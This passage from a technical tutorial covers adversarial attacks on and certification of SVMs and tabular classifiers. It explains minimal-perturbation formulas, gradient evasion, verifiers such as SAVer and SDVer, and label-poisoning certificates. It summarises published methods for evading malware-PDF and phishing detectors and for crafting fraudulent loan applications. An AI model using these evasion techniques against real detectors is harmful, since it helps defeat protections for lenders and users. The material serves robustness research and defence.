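4. Pass the result to a constraint solver, which adjusts as few features as it can until the record obeys the rules.

Successful attacks that obeyed the rules changed 15–30% of the features on average. On bank marketing data, about 12% of genuine test records broke at least one rule, and the rules missed about a quarter of the records the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

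The method needs gradients, so it does not run directly on tree ensembles, but Yadav and colleagues used it to attack kernel machines on three tabular datasets.

### From features to the real object

A model receives a row of numbers, but the attacker has to edit a file, a web page or a loan application. One edit can change several features. If a spammer posts extra tweets without links, the number of tweets rises and the percentage with links falls. A lender's software calculates some features only after submission, from the application and the lender's own records. Some edits, such as actually paying off a debt, also change the correct answer.

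Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this step on 11 real phishing pages that their detector had caught. They edited the web addresses and code by hand to try to produce the feature values that their attack had chosen. At best, about 55% of the pages evaded detection. The automatically discovered rules did no better than changing as few features as possible, because they did not capture subtle dependencies between different kinds of links. Eleven pages are too few to give a precise success rate, but they are enough to show that a valid-looking row may not correspond to any web page.

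It is safe to leave out an uncertain rule when certifying, because a certificate that covers some impossible records still covers all the possible ones, though it may be harder to obtain. An attack should enforce every rule known to hold, since otherwise it may succeed only on an impossible record and raise a false alarm. Exact methods for trees can include linear rules as extra constraints in the MILP.

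### Does a certificate make a model secure?

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) mainly argue that a certificate shows that the predicted class stays constant nearby, not that it is correct. Suppose a fraudster has altered an application enough to win approval, and the altered version lies 0.08 beyond the decision boundary. A verifier can certify that no change smaller than 0.08 would reverse the approval. A classifier that approves every application would get a certificate for each one, at any distance.

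In deployment the lender doesn't know the right answer, so it can't use a certificate to tell honest applications from altered ones. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers may use a different distance from the certified one, or a different kind of attack, such as stealing the model. Attackers could even use published certificates to rule out places to search. Cullen and colleagues also fear that the word "guarantee" will persuade organisations to neglect other defences, though they base this on how they expect people to read the word, not on observed cases.

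They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but still expect the false confidence to do harm.

Certificates are most useful for testing a model before deployment, when the correct answers are known. Suppose a lender certifies that 90% of its honest test applications are classified correctly under every permitted change. If future applications resemble the test set, an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen honest application and stays within the limits can succeed at most 10% of the time, even though the lender sees only the altered version. Real attackers may succeed more often if they deliberately start from applications like the uncertified 10%.

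Such a claim is also easier to refute than a report that attacks failed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one counterexample within the stated limits disproves a certificate, while a measured robust accuracy already allows for individual failures. Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate proves nothing outside those limits. For a lender, security therefore depends mostly on whether the limits match what applicants can do.

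### A specification for a credit model

In this example, the model correctly rejects a loan applicant who wants approval. The figures below are illustrative, and a real lender would base them on what its staff check. The division between borrower and lender largely follows Zeng and colleagues.

| Feature | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| Stated annual income | Up to 10,000 in either direction, never below 0 |
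| Months in current job | Up to 3 in either direction, whole numbers only, never below 0 |
| Amount requested | Up to 500 in either direction |
| Loan term | 36 or 60 months |
| Loan purpose | Any one option on the form |
| Monthly instalment | None directly; recalculate from amount, rate and term |
| Interest rate | None |
| Credit-bureau score | None |
| Recent credit enquiries | Increase of up to 2, no decrease |
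| Lender's internal risk grade | None directly; recalculate if it depends on the application |

The attacker may lower income as well as raise it, because applicants can understate their income and a tree ensemble can give them a better score for doing so.

Certifying a decision requires testing each combination of term and purpose separately, which makes 20 cases for two terms and ten purposes. For the 10,000 loan over 36 months, the instalment can range from 315.54 to 348.75. A verifier that handles only boxes can let the instalment vary freely within that range and still produce a valid certificate, but an attack must use the exact instalment.

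## Finding the nearest adversarial example for a support vector machine

For a linear SVM, a formula gives the minimal adversarial perturbation r* exactly. Polynomial and Gaussian kernels produce curved decision boundaries, and the usual attacks on SVMs with these kernels are searches that can miss the nearest adversarial example or find none.

### Linear SVMs

A change δ moves the score from f(x) to f(x) + w·δ, so the attacker needs w·δ to cancel f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve:

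|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the distance that measures the attacker's change, and q is the one that measures the weights. L2 pairs with itself, and L1 pairs with L∞. Some change always reaches the limit, so

r* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

Take w = (3, −4), b = −1 and x = (1, 0). The score is 2.

| Distance | ‖w‖q | r* | Attacking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 0.4 | (0.76, 0.32) |
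| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7, about 0.286 | (5/7, 2/7) |
| L1 | 4 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |

The L2 attack moves perpendicular to the boundary. The L∞ attack moves both features by the same amount, and the L1 attack changes only the feature with the larger weight. All three points lie exactly on the boundary, so an attack has to go slightly further to succeed. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Li and Cui, 2022) proves the L2 formula and adds a small constant to the score for this reason.

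For a linear SVM that separates images of handwritten 0s from 1s, the nearest attack had an average L2 length of 1.74, while the images averaged 8.79. For small colour photographs of dogs and trucks, the averages were 0.13 and 30.45.

Since the direction of the attack depends only on w and the predicted class, one fixed change can work on many inputs. A single change of length 0.5 altered the prediction for about 53% of the dog and truck photographs. A single change couldn't do much better, because pushing one class across the boundary pushes the other class further from it.

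### Features with limits

Suppose the second feature in the example cannot exceed 0.2, which rules out all three attacking points. Raising the second feature to its limit lowers the score by 0.8, and the first feature must fall by 0.4 to remove the remaining 1.2. The nearest attack is now (0.6, 0.2) under all three distances, and r* rises to 0.447 in L2, 0.4 in L∞ and 0.6 in L1.

With more features, a simple procedure replaces the formula:

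- **L1:** move the feature with the largest weight (ignoring sign) to its limit, then the next largest, until the score reaches zero.
- **L∞:** move all features by the same growing amount, leaving behind any that reach their limits.
- **L2:** do the same, but move each feature in proportion to its weight.

If every feature reaches its limit before the score reaches zero, no adversarial example exists. In the example, this happens if the first feature also cannot fall below 0.7, since the lowest possible score is then 0.3.

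### Several classes

Some multiclass SVMs give each class k its own linear score, fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, and predict the class with the highest. If that class is c, the gap between its score and a rival's is also linear, so the two-class formula applies to each rival in turn:

r* = min over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − fₖ(x)) / ‖w_c − wₖ‖q

*DeepFool* (2015) describes the L2 case geometrically. The inputs assigned to class c form a region with flat sides, and r* is the distance to the nearest side.

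The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose classes A, B and C have the scores 3x₁ − 1, 2x₁ − 1 and 4x₂, which are 2, 1 and 0 at the point (1, 0). The L2 distance from this point to the boundary between A and another class is the difference in their scores divided by the norm of the difference in their weight vectors. This distance is 1/1 = 1 for B and 2/5 = 0.4 for C.

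Voting between pairs of classes, known as one-versus-one, has no such formula, because changing one vote may not change the winner. Suppose A beats B, C and D, and those three each win one of their other two contests. Reversing the vote between A and B leaves them tied at two votes each. If the tie-breaking rule favours A, the attacker must also reverse a second vote, for example between A and C.

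The attacker then needs a point on the right side of several hyperplanes at once, and the distances to the individual hyperplanes do not give the distance to such a point. For linear SVMs under L1 or L∞, a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with a 0–1 variable for each vote can still find the exact minimum distance.

### Curved boundaries

A kernel SVM's boundary is flat only in the space into which the kernel implicitly maps the inputs. The formula still doesn't apply there because, as *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) explains, a ball of permitted changes around the input becomes irregularly shaped in that space.

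The toy model from Ranzato and Zanella, with the kernel (u·v)², shows the difficulty on a small scale. Multiplying out its four terms gives approximately

f(x) = 3.33 − 0.0650x₁² − 0.0276x₁x₂ + 0.0691x₂²

One approach is to treat the boundary as flat, use the linear formula with the gradient in place of w, and repeat from the new point. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes this as DeepFool's method for nonlinear classifiers. At (5, 1) the score is 1.64 and the gradient is about (−0.68, 0), so the first step raises x₁ by about 2.4. This changes the class but overshoots the boundary. A second step, back towards the boundary, ends 2.03 from the starting point. The true L2 minimum is 2.02, at about (7.02, 1.09).

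Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, instead solve for the attack directly. For an input of class +1, they look for a change δ and a positive number μ such that

2δ + μ∇f(x + δ) = 0 and f(x + δ) = −τ

where ∇f is the gradient and τ is a tiny margin that puts the point just across the boundary. The first equation requires the change to meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest L2 change must. With τ set to 0.00001, a standard equation solver found successful attacks for all 4,038 dog and truck photographs they tried on a Gaussian SVM.

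The attacks counted in that success rate may not have been the nearest ones. The toy model's boundary has two branches, and a second solution of the equations lies near (−7.06, −0.55), more than 12 units from (5, 1). Su and Li acknowledge that the problem may be nonconvex, in which case a solution can be the best in its neighbourhood but not the best overall.

### Gradient descent with a density term

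Biggio and colleagues set the attacker a different goal in 2013, which was to find the lowest score within a maximum distance. They reasoned that a defender could stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary by moving the decision threshold slightly. For the Gaussian kernel, the gradient is

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

If +1 is the malicious class, descending this gradient moves the input away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, and nearby support vectors have the most influence.

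Descent may also lead into a region that contains no training data, where the score says little and may never become negative. Biggio and colleagues therefore subtract a density term, which is large near known legitimate examples. The attack minimises

F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where the sum covers n legitimate examples, d is a distance (squared in the L2 version), h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. The search is projected gradient descent on F. It scales each gradient to length 1, so that every step is equally long, and stops when F no longer falls noticeably.

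Against a linear SVM trained on 100 images of 3s and 7s, the attack caused a 3 to be misclassified as a 7 with or without the density term. The altered image barely resembled a 7 without the term, but adding it made the image look like a mixture of the two digits.

A more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with keyword counts as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade the linear SVM. The attack followed the L1 procedure described above, raising the count of the most useful keyword to its limit before moving on to the next.

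Gaussian SVMs were harder to evade. The density term made the attack considerably more successful against the Gaussian SVM with γ = 1, but it hindered attacks on linear SVMs by making their path less direct. Attackers who didn't know the model did almost as well by training a substitute on only 100 files.

### When the gradient misleads

The Gaussian kernel decreases quickly with distance. For two images 8 units apart, it equals 0.53 if γ = 0.01, but about 10⁻¹⁴ if γ = 0.5. Therefore, far from every support vector, the score is almost exactly b and the gradient is almost zero. Scaling the gradient to length 1 restores the size of the step but does not correct its direction.

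For example, suppose a model with one feature and b = 0 has a support vector of class +1 at 0 and one of class −1 at 1, with αᵢyᵢ equal to 1 and −1 respectively. The boundary is at 0.5, so an input at −0.2 has an r* of 0.7.

- With γ = 1, the gradient at −0.2 is −0.18. Descent moves right and reaches the boundary.
- With γ = 10, the gradient is +2.68, nearly all of it from the support vector at 0. Descent moves left, where the score sinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

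In the second case the attack fails at every budget, so the model looks impossible to fool. Adding a density term can reverse the search direction. Using squared distance, h = 1, λ = 5 and one legitimate example at 1, the gradient of F at −0.2 is −0.16, so descent moves right, toward that example.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured this effect on handwritten digits. They gave gradient descent 30 steps to turn a 1 into a 2. It succeeded for every image when γ was 0.05, for 36.3% when γ was 0.125 and for 1.5% when γ was 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed above 98%. They concluded that a suitable γ makes an SVM much more robust to gradient descent without reducing its accuracy.

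Han and Rubinstein's improved attack shows that gradient descent can miss adversarial examples, so its failure doesn't prove that an SVM is robust. On ten-class SVMs with γ = 0.5, gradient descent succeeded for only about 24% of the images. It lowers the leading class's score, but the runner-up's score may fall too. If the scores drop from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, the prediction stays the same. The improved attack instead lowers the ratio of the leading score to the runner-up's, which must fall below 1 for the runner-up to win. It succeeded for 100% of the images, with changes of about the same average size as in the successful gradient descent attacks.

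The ratio works poorly when the runner-up's score is negative, because raising the leading score then also lowers the ratio. On a second set of digits where this happened, the success rate rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%. With two classes, the scores are equal and opposite, so the ratio is always −1 and the attack is useless. No stronger attack therefore explains the low two-class success rates, and they are weak evidence of robustness.

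### Checking a failed search

**Several starting points** can help the search avoid a misleading region. In the one-feature model with γ = 10, descent succeeds from any starting point between 0 and 0.5. Random starts are less reliable with hundreds of features, but Su and Li point out that a correctly classified training example from the other class is always a successful attack, though a distant one. A binary search along the line between that example and the input then finds a closer attack. In the one-feature model, a search between −0.2 and 1 converges to the boundary at 0.5. With more features, the distance to the attack it finds is an upper bound on r*, which further descent may lower.

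**Gradient-free attacks** use only the model's outputs. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) picks a random direction Δ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and estimates the gradient as

[L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ)] / (2a) · Δ

where L is the quantity to change and a is a small step. It then averages over several directions. For the linear score 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 1, the direction (1, 1) gives (−1, −1) and the direction (1, −1) gives (7, −7). Their average is (3, −4), the true gradient. Each direction needs only two evaluations of the model, however many features there are.

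**Bisection on ε** uses a fixed-budget attack to estimate r*. Trying large budgets also tests the attack. Once the budget is large enough to reach a training example of the other class, an adversarial example certainly exists, so failing to find one means the search is at fault.

Yadav and colleagues compared SPSA with projected gradient descent to check for gradient masking. SPSA was the weaker attack on most of their kernel machines, and they took this as evidence that the gradients were not masked. For example, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, their Gaussian SVM had a robust accuracy of 77.3% under SPSA and 50.7% under projected gradient descent.

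The exception was the random-feature approximation of the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖/σ). On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, robust accuracy at the same budget was 84.6% under gradient descent but 30.1% under SPSA. At 20/255, it was 81.1% under gradient descent and 8.6% under SPSA.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the failure to the approximation, which adds up waves of random frequency. For the Laplacian kernel, some of these frequencies are extremely high, so a small, rapid ripple can dominate the gradient. For example, 1 − 2x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) falls overall, but its gradient at 0 is +8. The average slope between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 is about −2.5, which has the right sign.

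For the other models, the check is less reassuring than it looks, because at budgets of 1/255 and above SPSA compared outputs only 0.001 either side of each pixel value. That distance is enough to smooth out fine ripples but too small to reach across a broad flat region. In the one-feature model with γ = 10, SPSA would move in the same wrong direction as gradient descent. Yadav and colleagues considered settings for their Gaussian SVMs that correspond to γ from about 0.014 to 200, which includes the values at which Han and Rubinstein's descent failed. Starting the search from training examples of the other class would be a more direct test.

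### Exact answers for nonlinear kernels

No general method for computing r* exactly with nonlinear kernels appears to have been published. In 2026, Yadav and colleagues still estimated r* by bisection with a gradient attack, and they named the nonconvex boundary as an obstacle to certification.

The problem is tractable in one special case, when the kernel is a degree-2 polynomial, distance is measured in L2 and the features have no limits. It then has a single quadratic constraint, so standard optimisation methods can find the global minimum even though the problem is nonconvex. For other kernels, branch and bound could in principle compute r* to any desired precision by dividing up the input region and bounding the score on each piece. But splitting the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image once can produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so a lower bound on r* is a more realistic goal.

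## Certifying a support vector machine

Most methods for certifying an SVM compute a range that contains every score the attacker can produce. If the range excludes zero, the attacker cannot change the class.

### A bound from the kernel

A kernel SVM is linear in the space into which the kernel maps its inputs. Write φ(x) for the point that represents x in this feature space. The score is then w·φ(x) + b, where w = Σ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), and a change δ alters it by w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the length of w times the distance between the two points. The squared distance is

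k(x + δ, x + δ) − 2k(x + δ, x) + k(x, x)

For the Gaussian kernel, the outer terms are both 1 and the middle one is −2exp(−γ‖δ‖²), so

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²))

The class cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than |f(x)|. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified L2 radius:

r = √(−ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖w‖²)) / γ)

If |f(x)| = 0.5, ‖w‖ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the fraction f(x)²/(2‖w‖²) is 0.25/8 = 0.03125, the logarithm ln(1 − 0.03125) is −0.0317, and r is about 0.25. If f(x)² is at least 2‖w‖², the logarithm is undefined, and no change to x of any size alters the class.

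The squared length of w, ‖w‖², is the sum of αᵢyᵢαⱼyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of support vectors. It is computed once per model, and certifying an input then requires only its score.

The certified radius can be far smaller than r*. The earlier one-feature model has support vectors at 0 and 1 with weights 1 and −1, and r* is 0.7 for an input at −0.2. With γ = 1, ‖w‖ is 1.12 and the score is 0.72, which gives a certified radius of 0.48. With γ = 10, where gradient descent failed at every budget, the certified radius is only 0.11.

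One reason is that the inequality is exact only if the attacker moves φ(x) straight towards the boundary. Real inputs occupy a curved surface in the feature space, and the shortest route to the boundary usually leaves that surface. The bound also ignores the positions of the support vectors and uses only the length of w. Yadav and colleagues describe a related feature-space bound, used in earlier work to train SVMs, as often over-conservative.

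Converting to L∞ weakens the result further. For an image of 784 pixels, an L2 radius of 0.25 guarantees only about 0.009.

### Interval arithmetic

Ranzato and Zanella built their verifier, SAVer, on abstract interpretation, a technique for checking programs by running them on sets of values instead of single values. The simplest set is an interval. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, and multiplying an interval by a negative number multiplies both ends and swaps them. An increasing function such as the exponential maps each end to the corresponding end of the result.

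To certify an SVM with intervals:

1. Replace each feature by the interval of values the attacker can choose.
2. Compute an interval for the kernel between the input and each support vector.
3. Multiply each interval by αᵢyᵢ, add them all up and add b.
4. If the result is entirely positive or entirely negative, certify the input. Otherwise return "unknown".

The toy model with kernel (u·v)² gives the input (5, 1) a score of 1.64. With an L∞ budget of 1, x₁ lies between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 0 and 2.

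| Support vector | Dot product | Its square | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 32 to 62 | 1,024 to 3,844 | 0.55 to 2.06 |
| (10, −4) | 32 to 60 | 1,024 to 3,600 | −13.61 to −3.87 |
| (8, 1) | 32 to 50 | 1,024 to 2,500 | −2.31 to −0.95 |
| (9, −5) | 26 to 54 | 676 to 2,916 | 2.82 to 12.16 |

Adding b gives a range of −9.23 to 12.74 (the table's weights are rounded), so the verifier returns "unknown". But the input is robust, because the true scores run only from about 0.89 to 2.35.

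The range is so wide because each feature occurs once for every support vector, and interval arithmetic lets each occurrence take a different value. The four lowest contributions come from different corners of the square, (4, 0), (6, 0), (6, 2) and (4, 2), and no input can be at more than one of them. The same problem appears in the expression x − x. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0.

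### Reduced affine forms

An affine form tracks where each part of a number's uncertainty comes from. If x₁ = 5 + ε₁, where ε₁ can be anything from −1 to 1, then x₁ − x₁ is exactly 0 because the two ε₁ terms cancel.

The dot product with (8, 7) is 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂. Squaring it gives

2209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)²

The last term is nonlinear but always lies between 0 and 225. SAVer replaces such a term with the midpoint of its range plus an error term, here 112.5 + 112.5εᵣ, where εᵣ also lies between −1 and 1.

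After multiplication by the αᵢyᵢ, the four coefficients of ε₁ are about 0.40, −3.48, −0.61 and 3.00. They add up to −0.68. If the occurrences of x₁ could vary separately, these terms could shift the score by about 7.5 in either direction. The coefficients of ε₂ cancel almost completely. Ranzato and Zanella obtain

1.64 − 0.68ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.75εᵣ

which lies between 0.20 and 3.07 and so proves that the input is robust.

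Their published calculation mistakenly takes the minimum of each remainder over only the four corners, which for (8, 7) gives 1 instead of 0. The correct minima widen the range to about 0.13 to 3.25, so the proof still holds.

Ordinary affine arithmetic introduces a new error symbol for every nonlinear operation, so a model with 10,000 support vectors would need at least 10,000 of them. *Reduced* affine forms collect all these errors in the single symbol εᵣ. The drawback is that errors from different support vectors always add up and never cancel.

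For higher-degree polynomial kernels, SAVer multiplies affine forms repeatedly. For the Gaussian kernel, it has to replace the exponential with a straight line. Between z = −1 and z = 0, for example, exp(z) stays within 0.039 of the line 0.961 + 0.632z, so SAVer uses the line and adds 0.039 to the error.

### Combining the two ranges

Affine forms do not always win. Take

(1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)²

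with both features between −1 and 1. Intervals give −4 to 16, while affine forms give −7 to 15. Intervals do better at the lower end because the interval for a square need not go below zero, whereas the affine form of the first square reaches −5. Since both ranges contain every possible score, so does their overlap, −4 to 15. SAVer runs both calculations and uses the overlap.

Ranzato and Zanella give the affine range in this example as −6 to 14, which is wrong because the input (1, −1) scores 15. They subtracted one error coefficient from the other instead of adding them. Their four-vector example adds the coefficients correctly, so the mistake may be confined to the text, but this step is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

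### Why two-class linear SVMs are fully settled

The score of a linear SVM can be rewritten as w·x + b, in which each feature occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of scores. For w = (3, −4), b = −1 and the input (1, 0), an L∞ budget of 0.2 gives scores from 0.6 to 3.4. All of these are positive, which certifies that no attack within the budget changes the predicted class. A budget of 0.3 gives scores from −0.1 to 4.1, so certification fails. The input (0.7, 0.3) has the score −0.1 and is therefore an adversarial example.

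SAVer is therefore complete for two-class linear SVMs if the permitted changes form a box. Completeness depends on the rewriting, because in the form that sums over support vectors, each feature would occur once per support vector, and the intervals would widen as they did in the toy example.

### What voting loses

For one-versus-one voting, SAVer verifies each two-class model separately and tracks the minimum and maximum number of votes each class could receive. If one class certainly wins under a model, SAVer adds 1 to both that class's minimum and its maximum. If the result is undecided, SAVer adds 1 to the maximum of both classes. SAVer certifies the input if the predicted class's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum.

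This can fail even when every two-class verifier is complete. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two permitted inputs:

- At one input, class 1 beats classes 2, 3 and 4 but loses to class 5.
- At the other, class 1 beats classes 2, 3 and 5 but loses to class 4.

Class 1 wins with three votes at both inputs, and no other class gets more than two at either. But class 5 wins each of its four contests at one input or the other, so its range extends to four votes, while class 1 is guaranteed only two. Counting votes this way ignores the fact that class 5 never wins all four contests at the same input.

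Without ties, this can happen only with five or more classes. With three or four, the winning class must beat every other class, and a complete verifier would decide each of those comparisons.

SVMs that give each class its own score have a similar problem. Suppose class 1 scores 3 and class 2 scores 2 at one input, and they score 1 and 0.5 at another. Class 1 scores higher at both inputs, but its range, 1 to 3, overlaps class 2's range, 0.5 to 2, so comparing the ranges cannot certify the prediction. For linear scores, computing the range of the difference between the two scores, as in the formula for r*, makes the answer exact again.

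### Rounding

All these ranges are calculated as if arithmetic were exact, but a computer's rounding could make them too narrow. SAVer therefore rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. With two decimal places, for example, the range from 0.123 to 0.456 would become 0.12 to 0.46. SAVer does this by switching the processor's rounding mode, which takes little extra time.

This keeps the verifier's own errors from producing a false proof. It does not cover rounding in the deployed SVM, so it would be prudent to certify only ranges that stay a small margin away from zero.

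### Speed and measured results

SAVer's interval calculation takes a few milliseconds per image, and affine forms never took more than half a second in the published tests. The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images.

Either calculation takes time proportional to the number of support vectors, N, which makes the method practical for much larger models than an exact search could handle. With n features, affine forms take time proportional to N·n·log n for the Gaussian kernel and d·N·n·log n for a polynomial kernel of degree d.

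SAVer proved that no perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.03 could change a Gaussian SVM's prediction on any of the first 100 MNIST test images. The same test also included DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. Of the kernels tested, the Gaussian had the highest certified percentages. Affine forms certified many more images than intervals did, though intervals sometimes helped.

SVMs trained on more images had lower certified percentages. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, but the models may have been just as robust and only harder to certify. More training images usually mean more support vectors, and each one adds to the error term. Attacking the same models would help distinguish the two explanations.

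They also ran the verifier on images the SVM had misclassified. It could prove that the prediction stayed constant for a much smaller share of these than of the correctly classified images. Wrong predictions therefore seem less stable than correct ones, as expected if misclassified images tend to lie near the decision boundary.

SAVer can handle any set of changes that forms a box. In one test, the attacker could set each pixel in a frame around the edge of the image to any value from 0 to 1, while the rest stayed fixed. Digits were much easier to certify than clothing, because their borders are mostly blank.

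### The Lagrangian dual method

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, treat certification as an optimisation problem:

minimise ŷ·f(x′) over all permitted inputs x′

where ŷ is the predicted class, +1 or −1. A positive minimum means that the input is robust. Finding the minimum exactly may be intractable, so their verifier, SDVer, computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the minimum is too.

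A one-feature model shows how this works. It has the kernel (uv + 1)², support vectors at 1 and 2 with αᵢyᵢ of −1 and +1, and b = 1:

f(x) = 1 − (1 + x)² + (1 + 2x)²

The input 0 scores 1, so its class is +1. With a budget of 0.5, the lowest score is 2/3, at x = −1/3, so the input is robust. SAVer can't prove this because both of the score ranges it computes include negative values. Intervals give −1.25 to 4.75, and affine forms give −0.25 to 3.

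The dual method gives each bracket its own variable, with z₁ = 1 + x between 0.5 and 1.5, and z₂ = 1 + 2x between 0 and 2. It then drops the two equations and charges for breaking them, at prices μ₁ and μ₂ called Lagrange multipliers:

L(μ₁, μ₂) = min of 1 − z₁² + z₂² + μ₁(z₁ − 1 − x) + μ₂(z₂ − 1 − 2x)

The minimum is over all values of z₁, z₂ and x within their intervals. Whenever the equations hold, the multiplier terms are zero and the expression equals f(x), so L never exceeds the true minimum, whatever the multipliers. L is also easy to compute because no term contains more than one variable, which lets us minimise over each variable separately.

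What remains is to find multipliers that make L as large as possible:

1. Start with both at 0. The minimum is at z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0, and x can be anything, say 0. L is −1.25, the same as the interval bound.
2. Compute how far each equation is from holding. Here z₁ − 1 − x = 0.5 and z₂ − 1 − 2x = −1. These two numbers form a subgradient, which gives the direction in which to change the multipliers.
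3. Add the subgradient, with a step size of 1. The multipliers become 0.5 and −1, and L rises to −1.
4. Repeat. The minimum is now at z₁ = 1.5, z₂ = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so the equations are off by 1 and 0.5. The multipliers become 1.5 and −0.5, and L rises to about −0.31.
5. Continue with smaller steps, and stop as soon as L is positive.

The best possible bound is 0.5, with multipliers of 2 and −1. This proves robustness, though it is below the true minimum of 2/3. When the true minimum is only slightly positive, such a gap can leave a robust input undecided, so the method is incomplete.

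For a real SVM, Liu and colleagues write the classifier as a neural network whose units compute the kernel step by step, with separate multipliers for the linear and nonlinear steps. The Gaussian kernel needs one unit for each pair of feature and support vector, so 784 pixels and 1,000 support vectors require 784,000 units. The Adam optimiser chooses the step sizes. The printed algorithm subtracts the subgradient instead of adding it, which would lower the bound, so the sign needs to be reversed.

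The comparison of SDVer with SAVer used four pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. For linear kernels the two verifiers certified the same percentages, as expected, because SAVer is already complete there. For polynomial kernels SDVer certified an equal or slightly higher percentage. For Gaussian kernels it certified a higher percentage on all four pairs.

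Liu and colleagues reported the size of these gains only in charts, without percentages. They used the first 100 images of each test set and tested only two-class models, so the results do not show how much of the improvement would remain with voting among ten classes. They concede that SDVer is no faster. It ran on a high-end graphics card with a limit of up to 10.35 million steps, while SAVer needs half a second on an ordinary processor. A sensible procedure would be to run SAVer first and use SDVer only on the inputs that SAVer leaves undecided.

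### Splitting the region, and categories

Branch and bound can tighten these ranges too. In the one-feature example, affine forms fail on the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5 but succeed on each half. The scores lie between 0.5 and 1.06 on the left half and between 0.75 and 2.81 on the right. With hundreds of features, the choice of splits becomes critical.

In *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, Pal, Ranzato and colleagues use the coefficients of the affine form to choose the splits when searching for an adversarial example. They first test the corner of the region where the linear part of the affine form most favours the attacker. If that corner is not an adversarial example, they halve the region along the feature with the largest coefficient and repeat the search on both halves until they find an example or run out of time.

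One of their examples shows why checking only the corners is not enough. A polynomial SVM has the score 2x₁² + 6.83x₂ + 1, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −0.293 and 0. All four corners score at least 1, but the point (0, −0.293), in the middle of the lower edge, scores about −1. Splitting the range of x₂ in half, and then the range of x₁, makes this point a corner of a smaller box.

The coefficients can also be used to measure feature importance. In the toy model at (5, 1), they are 0.68 for x₁ and 0.001 for x₂, so x₁ matters far more there. The calculation needs no test data, and Pal and colleagues found that it tracked the SVM's stability under changes to its features more closely than permutation importance, a common measure based on shuffling a feature's values. The coefficients are not certified importances, because they leave out the error term εᵣ, which has a coefficient of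 0.75 in this example.

Pal and colleagues' extension of SAVer also handles categories better. If an attacker can switch a one-hot encoded colour between red and green, intervals allow both columns to take any value between 0 and 1, which includes invalid records with both colours or neither. The extension instead stores two results for each column, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1.

The function x² − 3x + 1 equals 1 when x = 0 and −1 when x = 1, and the extended verifier keeps exactly these two values. Interval arithmetic gives the range −2 to 2 because it lets x be 0 in one term and 1 in another. For three categorical features with five options each, the extended verifier stores 15 pairs of values instead of 125 separate combinations.

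The verifier still loses some precision at the end, when it turns the columns back into intervals and adds them up. In one of their examples, the columns contribute −1, 3 and 3 for one category and 2, 3 and 2 for another. The totals are 5 and 7, but adding the columns' intervals gives a range of 4 to 8.

Pal and colleagues developed this method to test individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive the same decision. Once "similar" is defined as a set of permitted changes, testing fairness is the same problem as testing robustness, and certificates and counterexamples likewise bound the share of people treated fairly.

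### Certificates against poisoned labels

Poisoning changes the SVM itself. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, certify that the prediction for an unchanged input stays the same whichever training labels an attacker flips, up to r of them.

Certifying a support vector machine against flipped training labels is generally hard because each set of flipped labels leads to a different trained model. An earlier method, LabelCert, encodes both the choice of labels and the conditions for optimal SVM training in one mixed-integer linear program. It gives an exact answer but can handle only a few hundred training points.

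Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the difficulty by limiting the weights. SVM training caps each weight αᵢ at a constant C, which the user chooses, and their SVM has no constant term b. Every αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels are, if the absolute values of each training point's kernel with all training points, itself included, sum to at most 1/C. Under this condition, no training point's score can exceed 1 in size. The training loss penalises every point that scores below 1 on its correct side, so all the weights rise to the cap.

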